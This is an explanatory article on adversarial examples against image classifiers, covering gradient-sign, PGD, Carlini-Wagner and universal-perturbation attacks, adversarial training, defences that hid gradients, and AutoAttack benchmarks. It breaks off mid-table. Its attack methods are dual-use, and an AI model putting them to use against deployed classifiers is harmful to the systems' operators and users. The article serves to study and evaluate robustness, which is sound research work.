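# Adversarial examples as evidence that AI classifiers are fragile in images, video, audio and text

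## What an adversarial example is and what it is said to prove

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an AI model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 scanned handwritten digits, and it labelled 98.63% of the test digits correctly. It correctly labelled one of them as a 7, with a confidence of 0.9986 out of 1. The researchers then lightened or darkened each pixel of that image by at most 15% of the range from black to white, and the network labelled it as a 1, with a confidence of 0.7069. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people can read MNIST digits without difficulty under changes of up to 25%.

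Researchers have since built such inputs for photographs, road signs, medical scans, video, speech and text, and people often cite them as proof that AI classifiers are fragile. But "fragile" can mean several things, and an experiment that shows a classifier is fragile in one sense may provide little evidence about the others.

### The definition

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "stop sign" or "spam". A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The classifier, written f, takes such a list x and returns a label f(x). Its output depends on its parameters, often many millions of numbers, which training adjusts.

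Training relies on a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. The training program computes a gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a large set of labelled examples. Many attacks start by holding the parameters fixed and computing the gradient for the input instead. For an image, this gives the direction of change in each pixel that would raise the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise.

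Now take an input x whose correct label is y, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so that f(x) = y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes as long as x itself, such that:

- the size of δ is at most ε;
- f(x + δ) ≠ y;
- y is still the correct label for x + δ.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. A computer can check the size of δ and the classifier's answer, but no formula can check that y is still correct. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that the definition assumes a small enough change cannot alter what the input really is. This assumption is safe for photographs when ε is small, but text needs more care because one added word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In some uses, the change need not be small. An attacker can alter a malicious program as much as they like to get it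 past a detector, provided it still does its damage. Usage also varies a little between papers, and some count any altered input that the classifier labels differently from the original, even if it labelled the original wrongly.

The size of a perturbation δ is usually measured either by the largest change to any one number in the list, written ‖δ‖∞, or by its Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, each of which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a largest change of 1, the maximum possible, but a Euclidean length of only about 1.7. Shifting every number by 0.03 gives a largest change of only 0.03 but a Euclidean length of about 12. A limit on Euclidean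 length can therefore permit strong changes to a few pixels that a limit on the largest change would rule out, and the reverse is true of faint changes across the whole image.

Budgets for images are often written as fractions of 255 because digital images commonly store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step the file can record is 1/255 of the range. A budget of 8/255 allows every colour value to move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The budget for the digit 7 above was about 38 steps, which would be conspicuous in a photograph but is tolerable on MNIST because the digits are nearly pure black and white.

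A model that resists changes of one kind may not resist another. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a system for automated robustness tests, scored ten models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended image classifiers, under several measures of the size of a change. Average robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower than under the measure based on the largest single change alone, and the worst-case score was 23.5 points lower.

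### Access, goal and score

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual ways to attack without that access. The attacker can send inputs to the model and learn from its answers, which may include confidence scores or only the final label; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a different model and hopes that it also works on the target. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters.

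Even a "black-box" attacker knows something about the classifier. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the field, points out that such an attacker still knows what task the classifier performs, roughly what sort of data its makers trained it on and, for images, that the inputs are pixels. White-box tests assume an attacker who may never exist. Carlini and colleagues defend them with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands the black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

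Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label and is harder to carry out. For a defence the order flips, since resisting only targeted attacks is the weaker achievement. (Older security papers, including Biggio and Roli's, use "targeted" for attacks on particular users or inputs.)

Three figures summarise a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a specified attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal. In an untargeted test, robust accuracy falls by about as much as attack success rises, but this need not hold in a targeted test, because the model can give a wrong label that is not the one the attacker wanted.

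The digit experiment gives an idea of how far robust accuracy depends on the conditions. Hummel and colleagues ran two white-box attacks on their network, one that takes a single step along the gradient and one that takes 20 smaller steps:

| Budget ε (scale 0 to 1) | About how many steps of 255 | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% |
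| 0.05 | 13 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 27.89% | 6.02% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

Anyone could call this network robust or broken by choosing a suitable row. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the whole curve of attack success against perturbation budget, along with accuracy on unmodified inputs.

Measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack as well as the budget. In 2018 the inventors of adversarial logit pairing, a training method that pushes a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version, reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under targeted attacks at 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model at the same budget, but let the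 search run for up to 1,000 steps instead of the evaluation code's default of 20. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. The inventors replied that their own figures came from other models, which they had not released. Even so, the episode shows that a robust accuracy figure is only an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) therefore distinguishes "adversarial robustness", which means that no wrong answer exists within the budget, from "adversarial accuracy", which means that a particular attack did not find one.

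The same caution applies to attacks that fail. Hummel and colleagues also trained a spam classifier for text messages, then edited some spam by swapping letters for digits, adding spaces and appending a polite closing phrase. None of the edits changed a message's label to "not spam". But they chose the edits in advance and did not search for ones that would work on this classifier, so the result is weak evidence about what a determined spammer could do.

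A success rate therefore means very little without the budget, the access, the goal and the model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), one targeted attack succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% of the time, at the larger budgets, on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots and vehicles, warns against comparing rates across different goals, since causing a general drop in performance and forcing one chosen action are different risks. Even a fully specified figure is an average over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 doesn't show how small a change can fool the model on the most vulnerable inputs.

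### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, and call it a misconception that the subject began with their discovery in deep networks, as many papers say. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters that were linear classifiers, which in effect add up a weight for each word. A few well-chosen changes to the wording got a spam email past the filter and left it readable. Spammers were already doing much the same by hand, misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones.

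The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although they look unchanged to a person. Biggio and colleagues independently published a similar gradient method the same year.

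The finding was strange because random noise did much less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right. Perturbations chosen to fool the network brought accuracy to 0%, though they were only about one-sixteenth as strong. The networks were therefore much more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others.

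Larger and newer models are still vulnerable. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a targeted black-box attack that succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

### Three claims about fragility

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the early results that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They described these classifiers as having built a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data but fails on other inputs. This is a claim about what networks learn, and it is different from two others that people use the same experiments to support, that criminals can defeat AI systems and that the systems are unsafe even when nobody attacks them.

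The existence claim is that wrong answers lie very close to inputs the model gets right. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, using full white-box access and editing pixel values directly, even if nobody could do so in practice, because a single successful δ proves the claim for that input and robust accuracy gives a lower limit on how many inputs it holds for. Mathematicians can also study the claim without running an attack, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states it for a whole family of image networks.

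The attack claim is that an outsider can find such inputs and deliver them to a working system. White-box success on a stored file only partly supports this claim, because the attacker usually lacks the parameters, the perturbation has to survive a camera, a microphone or an upload, and the classifier may be part of a larger system with other checks. The attacker's motive also matters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack as a security problem should describe at least one realistic system with a plausible attacker. Some famous examples do not clearly meet this modest standard. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to make a self-driving car misread a road sign.

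The reliability claim is that adversarial examples show the system will fail in normal use, with no attacker present. Supporting it requires measuring how often the model errs on the inputs that normal use produces, such as signs in the rain or scans from an unfamiliar machine. An attack does not sample from those inputs. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in the image described earlier can take up to 17 values, and the attack chooses a combination because it makes the model err.

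Average error under disturbance differs from worst-case error. Average error is the mean of L(f(x + δ), y) when δ is random, where L is the loss. Worst-case error takes the largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) that any δ within the budget can produce for each x, then averages those values over the inputs. A model can score very well on one and terribly on the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 94.85% on clean images and 0.0% under strong attacks. But when random noise of up to 0.03, about 8 steps of 255, was added to the images it had got right, it stayed right 97.64% of the time. With noise of up to 0.12, that figure dropped to 47.07%.

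Worst-case tests can still help predict how a system will behave in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a directed search might find it. If a powerful attacker tries hard and finds no failure, that is strong evidence that random disturbances of the same kind will not cause one. A successful attack is much weaker evidence that random disturbances will cause failures, because it shows that a failure exists but not how often it occurs.

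Some researchers therefore measure "probabilistic robustness", which *Get Global Guarantees* defines as a cap on the share of nearby inputs that the model gets wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between average-case training, which is accurate but brittle, and worst-case training, which is robust but overly cautious. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 89.82% of the images that the ordinary network had classified correctly met a strict version of this standard, meaning that the network still classified them correctly under at least 99% of random disturbances of up to 0.03. This result applies to the random pixel noise they sampled, which only roughly approximates the effects of rain, glare or a different scanner.

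## Photographs: image classifiers with no defence

The first attacks on photograph classifiers were slow searches. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that would make a network give a photograph x a chosen wrong label l. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they used a standard optimisation program to minimise a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

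The second term is low when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong label l, and the number c sets how strong the penalty is for the size of the change. They adjusted c to find a small change that still produced l.

On AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers randomly chose which examples to print, so the famous photographs misclassified as ostriches were not picked for being unusually successful.

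The researchers also tested whether the weakness was an accident of the training data. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Changes computed for a network trained on one half made a network trained on the other misread only 5.9% of test digits. When the changes were scaled up to an average of 0.1 of the pixel range, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. Networks trained on separate images therefore still shared some of their mistakes.

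A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation. Their example became the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a pattern too faint to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file.

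People who cite the panda example rarely mention that saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase the attack. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the researchers altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, by too little to change the 8-bit version of the picture. The panda is good evidence that adversarial examples exist, but little evidence that an attacker could use them in practice.

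### The gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived their calculation from a much simpler classifier than GoogLeNet. Suppose a classifier computes one score, the weighted sum

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and answers "panda" if the score is positive. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may be larger than ε, the attacker can deal with each entry separately. To raise the score as far as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. In symbols, δ = ε·sign(w), and the score rises by

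ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. That amount grows with the number of inputs, n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. With random signs, every input still moves by one step, but the effects mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 ÷ 255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The shift from the aligned change is about 388 times that standard deviation.

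Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a common linear classifier. A shift of 5.9 would then take the classifier from 95% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one. A typical random shift would change its confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The ratio of 388 is the square root of the number of inputs. It is the highest possible for an image of this size because it assumes all the weights are equally large. If they follow a bell curve around zero instead, the ratio is about 310. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, it is at most 28. An attacker can therefore add up more small effects in a larger image.

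A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but for very small changes its loss behaves like one, with the gradient in place of w. The fast gradient sign method treats this approximation as if it held across the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attack moves each colour value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss for the correct label y, and needs only one gradient computation. To aim at a chosen wrong label, the attacker instead moves each colour value in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

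For a linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack raised this to 99% at a budget of 0.25. For networks, the method only approximates the most damaging change, but it still worked well. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, a network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images and assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

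The researchers took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Others dispute that explanation, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones.

### Projected gradient descent

If the network does curve, one large step may miss, because the gradient at the original photograph can be a poor guide to the gradient a few steps away. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), in detail and made it a standard test. It works as follows:

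1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move each colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, reset it to the limit. If it has left the valid range for a pixel, reset that too.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times. For a stronger test, start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

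In symbols, each round computes x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))), where Π is the projection.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 and can change each colour value by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. Leaving aside the random start, a value of 100 might move to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, the limit. If the gradient still points upwards, the projection holds the value at 108. If changes to other pixels have reversed the gradient's sign, the value goes back to 106, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

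PGD may not find the worst image within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks and the search climbs whichever is nearby. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack 100,000 times from different starting points on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack reached many different peaks, all of very similar height. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiment could not rule out a few much higher peaks that gradients rarely lead to.

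The digit network described earlier behaves the same way. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD on it from five random starts at a budget of 0.15, and accuracy ranged only from 32.36% to 32.54%. Accuracy was almost 28 percentage points higher after the one-step attack, so repeating the steps mattered far more than the starting point.

### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the greatest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this around. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they chose the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it, but they designed a much more effective search. Their attack minimises

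‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the chosen label t is from winning. A network computes a raw score for each label before it converts the scores to probabilities. Carlini and Wagner take the highest raw score among the other labels and subtract the score of t. The result is positive while another label is ahead. In the basic version, f stops at zero once t has caught up, so from then on the search has nothing to gain except a smaller change. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can require t to win by a margin.

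The number c again balances the two aims, and the attack uses binary search to find a small value that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. The best produced changes about a third as large as those from the worst, the ordinary training loss used in earlier attacks. They also rounded pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the images preserves the changes, unlike with the panda.

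They built versions of the attack for three measures of the change's size: the largest change to any single value, the Euclidean length (which they square in the search), and the number of pixels altered. They then attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with no defence, using 1,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly. The table gives the average size of the successful changes, with the success rate in brackets.

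| Attack and measure of size | Any wrong label | Average chosen label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, largest change | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Repeated gradient sign, largest change | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, largest change | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, Euclidean length | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
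| Carlini and Wagner, pixels altered | 48 (100%) | 410 (100%) | 5,200 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large a change it needed, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than the success rates. One step on the 255-step scale of pixel values is about 0.0039, so an average of 0.004 means that nearly every photograph needed a change of only one step. The 48 altered pixels are about one in 1,900, since Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels.

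The table also shows that the better search helps when the attacker wants a specific label. If any mistake will do, the crude one-step method works as well as the others, but it almost never produces a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner's attack always did, even for the label that the network rated least likely.

### Accuracy at a fixed budget

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives accuracies for four undefended networks on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes:

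| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% |
| VGG-16 | 82.52% | 41.36% |

These networks are less sturdy than they first appear, because the attack budget of 0.25 is tiny. That figure only makes sense as a Euclidean length, since moving every colour value by a quarter of its range would ruin most photographs. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about a sixth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needed an average length of 0.32 to fool Inception v3. VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 are within one percentage point of each other on clean photographs but 16 points apart under attack, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network resists.

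Undefended classifiers keep little accuracy at the budgets that researchers use more often. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the first section, for example, classified no images correctly under strong attacks. Networks trained on attacked images do much better. One in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still labelled 56.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255.

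### One pattern for many photographs

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on most photographs.

They started with a blank pattern, v, and went through 10,000 ImageNet training images one at a time. If adding v to an image already changed its label, they moved on. If not, they computed the smallest extra change that would change the label, added it to v, and brought v back within its size limit. They kept cycling through the images until v changed the labels of the share they wanted.

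The patterns worked just as well on photographs that had not been used to build them. The researchers built one pattern for each of six networks, changing no colour value by more than 10 steps out of 255, and tested them on 50,000 validation photographs. The pattern changed the label of 77.8% of the photographs for VGG-19, the most resistant network, and 93.7% for VGG-F, the least resistant. These are not quite error rates, because they include some photographs that the network had already misclassified. An attacker who can tailor the change to each photograph can also use the universal pattern, so the best tailored attack within the same limit must change at least as many labels.

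Random noise was again far weaker. On a network called CaffeNet, the universal pattern changed 85% of labels, compared with 10% for random patterns of similar size. Both kinds of pattern had a Euclidean length about 4% of a typical photograph's.

To explain why one pattern works on so many different photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that altered the classifier's label for each of many photographs, and found that these changes had a lot in common. A random mixture of 100 shared directions changed the labels of 38% of new photographs, nearly four times as many as random noise did. A network's weak directions around one photograph are often weak around others too, so the universal patterns suggest more order than Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. They had suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but scattered everywhere, much as the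 rational numbers are among the real numbers.

An attacker can prepare a universal pattern in advance and add it to any photograph without further calculation. They may not need the target's parameters, because a pattern made for one network can also work on others. A pattern computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, although one computed for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%. Building a pattern also takes little data. The researchers used 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to make a pattern that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The attacker must still get the altered pixels into the system.

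### Whether more training data helps

Most of the networks above learned from ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training photographs, and some newer models have learned from billions. A shortage of training images is probably not the only cause of adversarial examples, because these models should then resist them much better than they do.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested all of them on ImageNet's validation photographs, altered in six ways:

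- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent geometric masks, inspired by the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots;
- a second, more adjustable family of masks;
- objects from another photograph collection, COCO, pasted into the picture;
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions such as blur and noise;
- ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet's subjects.

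The researchers call these "black-box attacks", but none involves searching for a change that fools the particular model. They also have no size limit, and many are obvious to a viewer. The study therefore measures how well models classify images with visible disturbances not tailored to them, which is more relevant to the reliability claim than to the existence claim.

Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often models misclassified photographs they had first labelled correctly. On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. Their fitted line runs from about 36% at 1.2 million images to about 23% at 22 billion. That is a modest drop for 18,000 times as much data, and it probably overstates the benefit, because models trained on more data also tended to have more parameters. When the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase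 in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, or about 2 points over the whole range, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by 12.5 points.

The quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had a failure rate of 10.3%. Two large SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did nearly as well. But the models also differ in design and training method, so this comparison cannot show how much the selection of images contributed.

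People were better than the models at classifying the altered pictures. In a small test with six participants and ten distinct classes, people averaged more than 93% accuracy at every strength of one of the masks. At the greatest strength, even the best of the five models tested misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

None of this shows whether more data protects against optimised perturbations, and there is good reason not to assume that it does. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. In the linear example, a classifier could withstand random changes and still fail under an aligned change of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues found much the same in a real network. When they trained it on digits with random noise added, within the same size limit as their attack, it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4%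 for a network trained without noise. The commercial models that Nie and colleagues fooled in 2026 are also far larger than any classifier in the early experiments, so scale has not removed the weakness so far.

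## Image classifiers trained to resist attack

Larger training sets have not removed the weakness, but a different kind of training reduces it. In adversarial training, the training program attacks each image first, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard defence by using projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, and they stated the aim in one formula:

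min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and E is the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss an attacker looks for, and in the outer minimum the defender looks for parameters that keep this loss low. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program works on the two parts in turn:

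1. Take a batch of training images and hold the parameters fixed.
2. Run PGD on each image, for instance ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the new parameters change which perturbations do the most damage.

The second step takes a lot of computation because every step of the attack needs its own gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training round with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary round. One-step attacks need less computation, but networks trained on them may not withstand stronger attacks.

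Results from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, give an idea of the benefit. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 in both ways and attacked each version with an improved form of PGD:

| Budget | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
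| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |

The ordinary network is nearly useless against perturbations of 2/255. The adversarially trained network still classifies about half its test images correctly at 8/255, the size it was trained to resist, but its accuracy falls to 11.97% at 16/255. Its error rate on unaltered images is also almost 10 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. Adversarial training therefore increases the perturbation needed to fool the network on many images, but does not eliminate the errors.

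### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many of the other defences researchers proposed failed for the same reason. They made the gradient zero, random or misleading, which stalls a gradient attack and makes the defence look strong, but a better search can still find inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine had argued, without mathematical proof, that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits the inventors had set for attackers.

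They found three ways in which a defence can hide the gradient, and a way round each:

- **A step with no usable gradient.** Some defences clean up the image with a function g before the classifier f receives it, and g has no useful gradient. But g is meant to leave the picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the full system f(g(x)) forwards, then computes the gradient as if g had done nothing. The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.
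- **Randomness.** Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it, so a single gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- **Very long computations.** Some defences run the image through a network again and again, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the loop.

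Under these attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two more. Some researchers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, roughly what they had claimed.

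Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of a hidden gradient: a one-step attack beats one with many steps, an attacker without the parameters beats one who has them, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, even though the attacker can replace the whole picture. In any of these cases, the attack is probably at fault and the measured robustness is too high. Software can now do some of this checking. *Auto-ART* reports an automatic test that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to hide gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

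### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The inventors of a defence usually tested it themselves and had to choose the attack's settings. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove that choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds.

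Two of the four are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The first tries to raise the ordinary training loss, whose gradient can vanish. If a network multiplies all its raw scores by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the leading label rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. The second version therefore uses the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change this ratio.

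The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, guided only by the model's scores. This variety matters because a defence that stops one attack may do nothing against another. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against the first attack but only 40.22% against all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose answers did not depend on chance. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than their developers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only 3 points, from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and several later defences that had been reported as stronger were weaker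 under AutoAttack.

Measured robustness still depends heavily on the choice of attack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under a 20-step PGD attack, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack, less than a third of the gain measured with PGD.

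*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, which now covers more than 120 models. The organisers restrict the kinds of model that can enter, because a fixed set of attacks cannot measure every design reliably. They also worry that researchers will tune defences specifically to AutoAttack. They therefore invite outsiders to attack the listed models with methods made for each one, and want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

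### The best models and what they give up

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench had lost on unattacked images. The last column of this table compares the models with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same design, which was possible for 90 of them. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Models | Leader, clean | Leader, robust | Average, robust | Average clean accuracy lost |
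|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% | 7.92 points |
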